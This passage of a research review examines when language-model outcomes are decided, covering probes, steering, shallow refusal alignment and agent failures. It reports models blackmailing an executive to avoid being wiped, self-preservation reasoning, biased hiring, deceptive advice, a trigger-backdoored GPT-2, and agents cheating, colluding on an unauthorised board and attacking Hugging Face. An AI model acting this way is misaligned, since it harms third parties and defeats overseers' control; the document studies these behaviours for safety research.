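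Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two signals in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial logic puzzles with several named candidates. In correct solutions by Qwen3.5-4B, they looked for the first mention of a wrong candidate that came before any mention of the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the activations at the token just before that mention, one to predict the candidate about to be named and the other to predict the final answer. The first was right in 96.6% of cases, against a baseline of 23.4%. The second was right in 22.1%, against a baseline of 18.6%, too small a difference to count as a detection. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 86.7% and 24.0%.

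Han and colleagues also used the probe to track the final answer around its first mention in the model's conclusion. The probe was right in 18% of cases sixteen tokens before the mention, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the mention, its accuracy had fallen back to 39%. A researcher who saw only the rise could easily conclude that the model decided on its answer during it.

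A probe can also fail because it is too weak. To test for this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B to 32%, so the probe could detect at least some answers in that form. The model might still store its answer in another form that this probe can't detect.

The same paper reports the reverse result in another setting. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about MMLU questions, a probe read the model's final answer much better than the option it was about to mention. The probe's accuracy was 63 percentage points above always guessing the most common letter for the final answer, compared with 23 points for the next mention. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe could read the final answer with a margin of 40 points. It was tracking what the model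 would answer, not just which option was right, since on the 102 questions the model got wrong, it gave the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%.

Han and colleagues can't say why the order reverses, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed together. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next mention did not train properly on the puzzles, so the comparison produced no valid result.

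The objection is most serious for readings taken late in the reasoning. The probe for parity succeeds only after the last digit, when the model is about to state its answer, and Mendi and Bent note that a probe at the end of the reasoning may recover information from the text the model has just written. The objection is much weaker for Boppana and colleagues' early readings on MMLU, which come before the model discusses the options, and Han and colleagues' own MMLU result supports this. The tool-calling probes read activations before any reasoning, so they more likely succeed because the prompt makes the choice obvious.

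### What changes when researchers steer the model

Steering can show whether changing the activations changes the outcome. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations just before reasoning in cases with a tool call and subtracted the average for cases without one. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model ran. The paper reports that this reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and test. At the highest strength, the detailed results range from 11% for removing tool calls from GLM-Z1-9B on one test to 79% for adding them on the other. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed a decision.

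The written reasoning often adapted to the change. In one example, a user asked to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On that test set, two language model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that Qwen3-4B made only with steering. They judged that 53 of these rested on invented facts, default values or user intentions.

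These results show that the direction can influence tool calls, but not that the model decided before reasoning. The researchers computed the direction from activations before the reasoning but applied it throughout, including while the model reasoned, so it could have acted at any point, or a little at every token. On the same test, steering Qwen3-4B added a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without it, which suggests that the reasoning matters. If the reasoning only justified a choice already made, one wouldn't expect it to double the effect. Applying the direction only at the last token of the prompt would be a better test of an early decision.

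Steering can also change the next words without changing the outcome. In an exploratory experiment on their puzzles, Han and colleagues took the activations from just before the model named one candidate and replaced them with activations from just before it named a second. The model then named the second candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. Their planned steering experiment had failed its check, so they draw no firm conclusion about what causes the final answer.

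Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, replaced a vehicle-control model's written reasoning with incorrect reasoning, and its navigation score fell from 72% to 12%. This shows that incorrect reasoning can change the model's actions, but the model might have chosen the same actions without its usual reasoning.

### What counts as evidence of commitment

An outcome is committed when further generation would almost never change it. Forced answers measure this only indirectly. A forced answer that stays the same until the end of a run shows that one continuation kept it, but other continuations might not have. Researchers also identify the last change by looking back from the end, but during the run a temporary answer can look just like a final one.

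Early stopping is a better test, because a program must predict during the run whether the answer will last. Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as their probe was 95% confident on MMLU, or 80% confident on GPQA-Diamond, and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the model's accuracy on both benchmarks and saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise when a forced answer was final. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH, stopping at the first such signal kept 89% of the accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens, while waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. On logic puzzles that were not in the probe's training data, accuracy fell from 97% to as low as 86%.

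The probe also did better than cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length, so the average position of the boundary poorly predicts where it falls in a particular run. Xu and colleagues were more cautious and skipped the reasoning only when a probe was very confident within the first five tokens. For Qwen3-32B, this almost never reduced accuracy, but it applied to only 2.8% of questions on average across the tasks.

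Overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, since a longer run may correct some mistakes and introduce others. Stopping early leaves a wrong answer in the runs where later reasoning would have corrected it. A monitor that stopped reading at the same point would miss those late changes, however rare they were.

A probe's accuracy limits how much can still be undecided. Suppose a probe predicts the final answer correctly in 90% of new runs before the reasoning starts. The most likely answer must then have an average probability of at least 90% at that point, because no probe can do better on average than always picking the most likely answer. This holds whatever the probe is detecting, as long as researchers don't choose the runs or positions by looking at the later text. Han and colleagues' rise to 86% doesn't meet that condition, because they selected the token just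 before the model wrote its answer.

A probe can fail to predict an answer that is already nearly settled. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of Han and colleagues' puzzles, so the prompt had almost entirely determined the outcome, yet at the end of the prompt their probe predicted the final answer no better than chance.

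## Refusal of harmful requests and the first tokens of a response

When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the refusal usually shows in its first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma model of similar size began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Refusal has since become the best-documented example in safety research of a decision that seems to be made early and within a few tokens.

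### Where safety training changes a model

Qi and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model from its *base model*, the version that can continue a text but has not yet learned to refuse. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each instruction. At every position k in these answers, they gave both models the instruction x and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer y, and compared their predictions for the next token:

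D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here π_aligned and π_base are the next-token probabilities of the trained model and the base model. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the average divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The paper calls this pattern shallow safety alignment. As a result, a model's safety can fail once a response has departed from its usual opening.

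The curve is measured on harmful answers that another model wrote, so most of it covers situations that the trained models would rarely reach on their own. It provides little evidence about the later tokens of a refusal.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar curve for Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 late in the response, which is still more than a quarter of its initial value. They also counted the tokens that were more probable under the base model than under the trained model. In harmful contexts this count fell from 45 at the first three positions to 35 after about fifteen tokens, and in harmless contexts it fell from 30 to 25. The most frequent of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so part of the difference between the models, and part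 of its decline, seems to be stylistic. The counts also compare a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, which adds differences unrelated to safety training.

How far into a response the change extends depends on the training method. For example, the staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of unsafe answers at tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

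### Why the later tokens of a refusal teach little

Base models can already complete a refusal when given its opening words. When Qi and colleagues forced the Llama and Gemma base models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to explain why training changes the first tokens most.

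In the simplest form of safety training, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and each update raises the probability of every token in the refusal, given the tokens before it. The loss for a token with probability p is −log p. Its gradient with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is −(1 − p). The gradient therefore has a magnitude of 0.98 for an opening token with a probability of 0.02, but 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 0.99.

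To turn this into a theorem, Lyu and colleagues assume that after some position the base model gives each token of the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. From there on, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the model's weights is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits. One update therefore barely changes the model's predictions at these later positions. The assumption still holds in a slightly weaker form after the update, so the same argument applies to the next one. The argument also covers direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

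The theorem assumes part of its conclusion. It limits the size of each update so that the weights can move only a fixed total distance, however many updates there are. It also assumes that this distance is enough to make the model refuse in its first few words.

The data fit the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities for 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They describe this as support for a soft version of the assumption, since many different words can continue the same refusal.

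At an average probability of 0.5, the push on each token is still half of its maximum. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote has 325 tokens, so its late tokens together could easily outweigh the first five. The explanation works only if most of the late signal concerns wording, such as whether the model writes "illegal" or "unlawful", rather than whether it refuses. That is plausible, but measuring the probabilities doesn't test it.

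### Does the model decide at its first tokens?

A large change at the first tokens doesn't by itself mean that the trained model makes its decision there. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) provides the closest theoretical link by applying the martingale argument to harm. For a yes-or-no judgement of harm, Young's "harm information" at a token is the expected squared change in p_t.

Young proves that training against expected harm has no gradient at tokens with zero harm information. When the training pressure λ is small, the KL divergence at a position is at most of order λ² times the harm information there. So a large divergence at the first tokens would mean that the harmfulness of the answer was still undecided at those tokens.

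But the harm information in this result describes the base model, so it shows where outcomes were still undecided before safety training. After safety training, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the 330 instructions when nobody interfered with its output. For these requests p_0 is close to 0, so the outcome is almost settled before the first token. The proof also treats each position as having its own parameters. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can also change later ones.

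If the outcome is nearly fixed before the reply starts, some sign of it should be present while the model reads the prompt. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe such a sign in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, using a method from earlier work by Arditi and others. As with the direction for tool calls, they subtract a model's average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, at the tokens after the user's instruction. This gives a candidate "refusal direction" for each layer and token position. They keep the candidate that best controls refusal. Adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones. At the last token of the prompt, the activations match this direction less closely for prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

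*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports the related result that a model's safety assessment can be read much more clearly from the special tokens that introduce the assistant's turn than from the text the model generates.

These results show that information about harmfulness is available before any output and affects refusal, but they don't show that the decision is complete by then. The direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, so it may mainly reflect a request's topic. As with the steering of tool calls, the switch test also doesn't show when the direction takes effect.

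A model can also answer safely without the stock opening. About 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 330 replies began with neither of its two usual phrases, and none of these was harmful.

Forcing an opening can change the outcome a lot even if openings account for little of the variation between ordinary runs. Suppose the Llama base model opened with "I apologize, but I cannot" in one run out of a hundred, and every request had the average rate of harmful answers. This opening would account for only about 2% of the expected squared change in the outcome probability, although forcing it lowers the share of harmful answers by 66.5 percentage points. The contrast is even greater in the trained model because its openings hardly vary. The first tokens are therefore a good place to change the outcome of a run, but on ordinary harmful requests a monitor may learn little from them beyond what the prompt already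 revealed.

Borderline requests could be different. If a model refuses a request in half of its runs, something after the prompt must decide the outcome, and the opening of the response is an obvious candidate. The deciding token need not be the first, since "I" can lead to either "I can" or "I cannot". Resampling such replies after each token would show where the outcome is decided. The KL curves can't show this, because they compare two models and don't track one model's chance of refusing.

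### Models that deliberate before they refuse

A reasoning model may write several paragraphs before it answers, so its first token may have nothing to do with refusing. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies a model that first writes an assessment, then a token that states its decision. The paper compares this model with an unaligned version that uses the same format. The divergence between them is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token, and then gradually disappears.

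Both versions also differ sharply from the base model, starting at the first token, because the base model begins to answer immediately while the other two begin with an assessment. Someone who compared the safety-trained model only with the base model might mistake this early divergence for a safety decision, when it mostly reflects the format. The same problem may affect the original measurement, because a chat model differs from its base model in much more than its refusals.

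*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a divergence that stays high through the reasoning and the final answer on safety prompts, but very low on general prompts. This contrast makes it more likely that the divergence concerns safety. But both papers' methods are designed to change where alignment takes effect, so the results show that a reasoning model's safety training doesn't have to concentrate on the first tokens, and are weaker evidence about how reasoning models usually behave.

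The peak near the decision token is roughly what we would expect from the learning-dynamics argument. While an assessment could still lead to either verdict, the words that state the verdict are hard to predict, so the model can still learn from them. Once the verdict is stated, the remaining words are easier to predict. The change from training can therefore be concentrated somewhere other than the start of the response.

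As in the studies of tool calls, it is less clear whether the deliberation determines the decision or the prompt has already determined it. Resampling the deliberation from different points would show how often the decision changes.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) uses "shallow" in another sense, to describe models that reject harmful prompts without reasoning about why they are harmful. A model could fit that description even if safety training had changed every token of its refusals.

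### Text diffusion models

Masked diffusion models don't have to generate text from left to right, so steps early in generation can be studied separately from positions early in the text. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the KL measurement on two trained versions of LLaDA, using 150 harmful prompts and harmful answers from the LLaDA base model. Each answer was revealed one token at a time in three orders: left to right, by the model's confidence, and at random.

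In all three orders, the divergence was high for the first tokens generated and then fell quickly. In the random order, those tokens can appear anywhere in the text, so the early concentration of divergence depends at least partly on the order of generation, not just on the position of the words.

Some of the decline might occur without any safety training. As more of a text is visible, the missing words become easier to predict, and any two competent models will tend to predict the same ones. Plotting the same curve for harmless answers would show how much of the decline this explains. The objection also applies to left-to-right models.

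Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found that when LLaDA and Dream generated normally, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the model's top choice within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2–8% of positions in the text. To separate timing from position, they placed the phrase "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different positions in an otherwise blank 128-token answer before denoising began, so only its position varied. The base models then filled in the rest.

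| Position of the refusal phrase | Unsafe answers, LLaDA base model | Unsafe answers, Dream base model |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| Beginning of the answer | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 12.5% of the way through | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

The refusal phrase worked best at the beginning, but on LLaDA it halved the rate of unsafe answers even when placed three quarters of the way through. A small part of this effect might come from the scoring, since another language model judged the finished answers, including the refusal phrase.

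In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the timing of the intervention. At one chosen step, they fixed a refusal word in place if it was the model's top choice for some blank, and otherwise left the run unchanged. This helped most at the very early steps and made little difference to the base models after step 8. Late in a run, few blanks may have a refusal word as their top choice, so the effect could fade because they intervened less often.

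*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie et al., 2025) avoided this problem by forcing the word "Sorry" into the first position of LLaDA's answer at a fixed step, whatever the model was predicting. Inserting the word early reduced unsafe answers by about 22.6% more than inserting it in the middle of the run. The timing therefore seems to matter, although this test covers only one word in one position.

An early sign of refusal doesn't mean that the model will refuse. Wang and colleagues tracked the first 16 positions of each answer and checked whether a refusal-related word was ever the top choice for a blank:

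| Model and outcome | Refusal word was a top choice | Model filled it in | Average length of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe answers | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe answers | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe answers | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe answers | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

On this evidence, the model came close to writing a refusal word at some point in nearly every unsafe answer. A monitor that checked only whether this happened would be useless, but one that measured how long it lasted might do much better.

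The 98% and 96% are probably too high. The word list for Dream includes "information", "really" and "important", which are also common in helpful answers. Wang and colleagues removed words that also appeared in harmless replies, but they checked this on programming tasks, where such words are rare. The safe answers were also mostly refusals, which contain refusal words, so the difference in how often the model filled in the word is partly true by definition.

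Diffusion language models, like left-to-right models, have some information about the request before they produce the first word. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) derives a direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts while the whole answer is still blank. Lee, Han and Kim also used LLaDA's activations to score how harmful each token in its first block of text looked. This score was weak early in the process and strong later.

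That late rise is consistent with the early refusal signals. Activations can register harmful content more strongly once the text contains it, so the score may reflect the text rather than the model's decision. A risky token also doesn't commit the model to an unsafe answer. Of the tokens that looked risky when the model filled them in, 80% still looked risky 32 steps later in runs that ended unsafely, compared with 64% in runs that ended safely.

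Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, conclude that the middle of the answer matters more for LLaDA's safety than the beginning. But they tested different kinds of phrases in the two places, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from that of wording. When Wang and colleagues used the same phrase in every position, it had the most influence at the beginning.

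Xie, Song and Luo also recorded the order in which LLaDA filled in its answers to 50 harmless and harmful prompts. The average position of the new words rose almost linearly with the number of steps, at nearly the same rate for both kinds of prompt. In ordinary use, LLaDA therefore writes roughly from left to right, and its first steps mostly produce the first words of the response. Early steps and early positions differ mainly when researchers change the order or insert words themselves.

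## Deception, blackmail, hidden bias and agent misconduct: where these decisions form

A refusal usually comes in the first words of a reply and uses stock phrases. Blackmail, lies and biased hiring decisions have no fixed place or wording, and a model may reason at length before producing one. To learn when these outcomes are decided, researchers have to study the reasoning itself or, for agents, runs that can last hundreds of steps.

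### Blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applied resampling to a test in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a company. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe.

The study covered four reasoning models: two Qwen models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra. For each model, the researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence of reasoning. A language model sorted the results into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The researchers also had each sentence labelled by content, such as spotting leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

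A model can return to an idea after resampling has removed it, so Macar and colleagues resample again whenever a similar sentence reappears, until the idea no longer appears in the rest of the reasoning. They define an idea's *resilience* as the number of interventions this takes. They then compute the KL divergence between the outcome distributions of runs where the idea never returns and runs that contain the original sentence.

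Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Removing them barely changed the outcome. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome at even odds. Sentences that set out a plan, such as an email telling Kyle that his affair will come out, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues describe these planning sentences as the points where the model commits to blackmail.

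The result for plans is partly true by definition. A model can hardly blackmail someone without planning to at some point, so most runs in which no such plan ever appears will not include blackmail. All types of sentence were roughly equally important under the study's simpler measure, which requires only that the next sentence be different.

The self-preservation result is also narrower than it looks. Every continuation starts from a prompt that threatens to wipe Alex, so the experiment removes a statement of the motive but leaves its possible cause in place. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and note that a motive could operate inside the model without appearing in the text. The reported values are also suspiciously small. If two outcomes were equally likely, sampling error alone would make two sets of 100 continuations differ by about 0.01 on average, which is more than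 the reported values. Unless the researchers pooled many more continuations for each value, the outcome was probably almost certain by the time most of these sentences appeared, in which case no sentence at those points could have had much effect.

### Sentences the model could have written itself

Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent blackmail, and a similar threat to leak private information, by adding sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from different models or from other runs of the same model. For comparison, they sampled many next sentences from the model itself at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

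The inserted sentences had almost no effect on the outcome on average. The model's own sentences had a much larger effect, and some types eliminated blackmail. Text from elsewhere often fits badly with the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignores it or soon overrides it. In the blackmail runs, inserted sentences changed the model's immediate plan in 62–65% of cases, nearly as often as its own sentences did (67%). Because the two kinds of sentence differed much more in their effect on the final outcome, the model seems to have often soon returned to its original plan after an insertion.

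The handwritten sentences and the model's own may differ in more than fit, because the researchers matched them by a rough numerical measure of meaning. For example, the model's own sentence might express doubt and also propose writing to the board instead, while the handwritten one only expresses doubt. Even so, the comparison shows that a weak effect from editing a model's reasoning by hand doesn't mean the outcome was already settled.

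### Hints and hiring decisions

The same paper found no single decisive sentence when a hint misled a model. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered general-knowledge questions, sometimes with an added line that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers selected 40 questions on which the model gave the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint than without it. For each question, they chose one run in which the model gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They copied progressively longer parts of this run's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each.

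The more reasoning Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Models that had seen a hint also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less frequently. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to double-check, so it may be hard to identify one sentence as the lie.

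These curves don't show when the original run was decided, because the continuations were generated without the hint. If the hint alone had made answer B 95% likely before the first sentence, the original run would have been nearly settled from the start. But without the hint, the copied reasoning might still raise the probability of B only gradually, as one-sided arguments accumulated. Locating the decision would require continuing the run with the hint in place.

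Hiring decisions showed a similar spread. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, based on résumés that were identical except for names suggesting a Black or White man or woman. For eight résumés that received mixed decisions, the researchers generated 500 runs per name and continued each run once from every sentence. A single continuation reveals little about a sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences across runs and averaged their effects. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified pushed strongly towards rejection. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" coincided with rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

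The researchers then compared Black women with White men, the two groups with the largest gap in decisions. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for the group that got more interviews, though the correlation was weak (0.25). A separate regression attributed 77.5% of the gap to which kinds of sentence appeared, but it did not use resampling, so sentences that state the verdict could statistically account for much of the gap without causing any of it.

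### Advice to deceive

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would lose you a raise. The model recommends one of two options, so the study measures whether models advise deception, not whether they lie themselves. When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning first made them more honest, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

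Yuan and colleagues forced the model to answer after every sentence of reasoning to track how its choice developed. They report results for Gemma-3-4B, using only runs in which reasoning had reversed the immediate answer, with equal numbers in each direction. Runs that ended in deceptive advice reached that answer later, switched more often and took longer to settle than runs that ended in honest advice. Stretches of deceptive answers were also shorter than stretches of honest ones. In both groups, the forced answer usually settled long before the reasoning ended.

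Honesty has a head start partly because the instruction to reason first was often enough to make the forced answer honest before the model had written anything. The selection of runs also matters. Reasoning usually moves these models towards honesty, so a run that moves towards deception is unusual, and one might expect it to take a less direct path.

Yuan and colleagues propose that this pattern arises because deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of the model's activation space, so small disturbances tend to push the model back to honesty. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled new reasoning or added noise to the activations, deceptive answers changed much more often than honest ones.

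For newly sampled reasoning, this difference follows from deceptive answers being rarer. In two independent runs on the same dilemma, a deceptive answer followed by an honest one is as likely as the reverse, so on average there are as many flips in one direction as in the other. If 20% of all answers are deceptive, there are four honest answers for every deceptive one, so deceptive answers flip at four times the rate of honest ones. This is true whatever the geometry, and the same reasoning applies to rewordings unless the original wording is special in some way.

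In a more direct test, the researchers blended the final activations of two runs in varying proportions. In Gemma-3-12B, the answer both runs gave kept a probability above 50% at every proportion for all 192 honest pairs, but for only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. Qwen-3-4B showed no difference between honest and deceptive pairs without added noise, and only a small one with it.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could predict the advice from Gemma-3-27B's reasoning. They cut the reasoning off just before the decision became explicit, on average about four fifths of the way through the text. Gemini correctly predicted 97% of the honest endings but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which they describe as no better than chance.

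The reader missed nearly half of the deceptive endings, but it wrongly predicted deception in only 3% of honest cases, whereas random guessing would get half of those wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of both endings, about 95% of its predictions of deception were therefore correct. If only 20% of endings were deceptive, the figure would still be about 82%.

The missed cases could have been undecided at the cut, or decided in a way the reader couldn't recognise. Resampling from the cut would distinguish these possibilities. A replication on three models kept the first 1,000 words of reasoning instead. The reader then predicted 70–81% of deceptive endings, but some of those excerpts already stated the decision.

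### Misaligned reasoning without words

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) reports signs of misaligned reasoning that are strongest at the start. The study used a *continuous thought* model, which feeds its activations back in as input instead of writing its reasoning in words. Ramjee trained GPT-2, a very small language model, to respond to two trigger tokens in the prompt, T and O. T alone was meant to make the model reason about immoral options but still produce a moral action. T and O together were meant to make it produce an immoral action. In tests, the model produced a moral action in 91.7% of cases with T alone, 93.8% with O alone and 12.4% with both.

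Ramjee trained probes at each of six steps of wordless reasoning to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with O alone. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish runs with T alone from runs without triggers, although both kinds of run usually end in a moral action. Their accuracy fell from 89.4% at the first step to 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as the model first forming an immoral plan and then suppressing it.

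The probes may have detected only the trigger, T, because in both comparisons only one group has T in the prompt. Traces of the trigger could be clearest right after the prompt and then fade, whether or not the model formed a plan. A trigger that had no effect on the reasoning would provide a control. The triggers also determine most of the outcome before the reasoning begins, which leaves little for the reasoning to change in these runs.

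The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues tracked changes in forced answers while ordinary models reasoned in words, and Ramjee measured how long a probe could detect a condition set in the prompt. Neither resampled the reasoning from successive points, so neither study shows how the probability of the final outcome changed over a run.

### Where agent runs fail

Agents also take in new information as they work, such as search results, error messages and replies from people. One of these inputs, rather than the agent's own actions, may therefore settle the outcome. Most research on where agent runs go wrong concerns ordinary task failures, but it can show how outcomes develop over long runs.

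*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 systems in which several language models work together. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step with the *decisive error*. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run unfold correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *TRAJDEBUG*.

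A decisive error may not be a decision point, because its definition assumes an ideal continuation, while the outcome probability depends on what the agent would actually do next. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that it would repair in nine runs out of ten. Its chance of success falls only slightly at the mistake, then drops sharply later if it fails to notice the problem. Annotators would still label the original mistake as decisive.

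Agents often repair their mistakes. In 50 failed runs, Qi, Yin and colleagues counted 381 errors, and the agents later repaired 62% of the 331 errors that were not decisive. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of successful runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three points in a run: the decisive error (step 4 in one example), the point after which the run never recovers (step 7) and the first visible sign of trouble (step 14). The point of no recovery resembles commitment, but annotators identify it from a single run, so they can't tell whether the agent would have recovered on another attempt.

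Studies differ on how early the decisive error comes. In the 1,140 failed runs that Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected in *LongRCA Bench*, the median length was 145 steps, and the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. In one of these runs, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly room price for the price of two nights, and a later check corrected another part of the budget but missed this error. In the 486 customer-service and coding runs that Qi, Yin and colleagues collected, decisive errors often came in the middle or later, because the agents gathered information before making important choices. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* found that the first errors in failed runs clustered near the beginning and the end.

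These positions are uncertain because people often disagree about them. Two annotators labelling the same run for Zhang and colleagues chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. The best automated method matched the final label in 24.1% of runs. The method in *TrajAudit* (2026) located 54–57% of errors in the middle of coding runs but only 19–26% of those in the first fifth. It often chose a later step, where a flawed plan first became visible in the agent's actions.

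*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) comes closer to measuring the outcome probability by estimating the value of continuing a coding run from successive points. In 47 runs, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and the point of no return came a median of 6 steps later. In 35 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits, although judges who labelled the failures placed 31% of their labels on edits. The paper attributes this to agents forming a wrong idea first and writing it into the code later.

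The agent was reading something in 81% of the decisive steps, compared with 75% of all steps. Only 17 of the 47 runs had a sharp drop, while the other 30 deteriorated gradually. The position of the decisive step also depended on how many further steps the continuations could take. In a repeat analysis of ten runs that allowed the full step budget instead of only the steps remaining, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six.

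Data sets that assign one decisive error to every run can make failures look more concentrated than they are. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) identifies runs that fail without any single decisive mistake and excludes them from its analysis of first mistakes. Who&When Pro, a larger data set described in *ReCast* (2026), avoids uncertain labels by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the runs that then fail. It contains 12,326 failed runs with a known inserted error, but the designers controlled where the errors went, so the errors' positions can't show where agents usually go wrong.

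### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs when the agents joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were supposed to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Some tasks were impossible, and many agents given one looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

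On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and posted them on the board. At about 04:40 UTC the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. After another agent confirmed the method, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents that discovered the board during the attack joined very quickly. METR reconstructed the times of individual actions, so they may be slightly off.

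Most of the agents that joined therefore did so within the same few hours of clock time, but at different points in their runs, because OpenAI had launched them in several batches. The arrival of a working exploit was a much better guide to when an agent would join than how far it was into its run.

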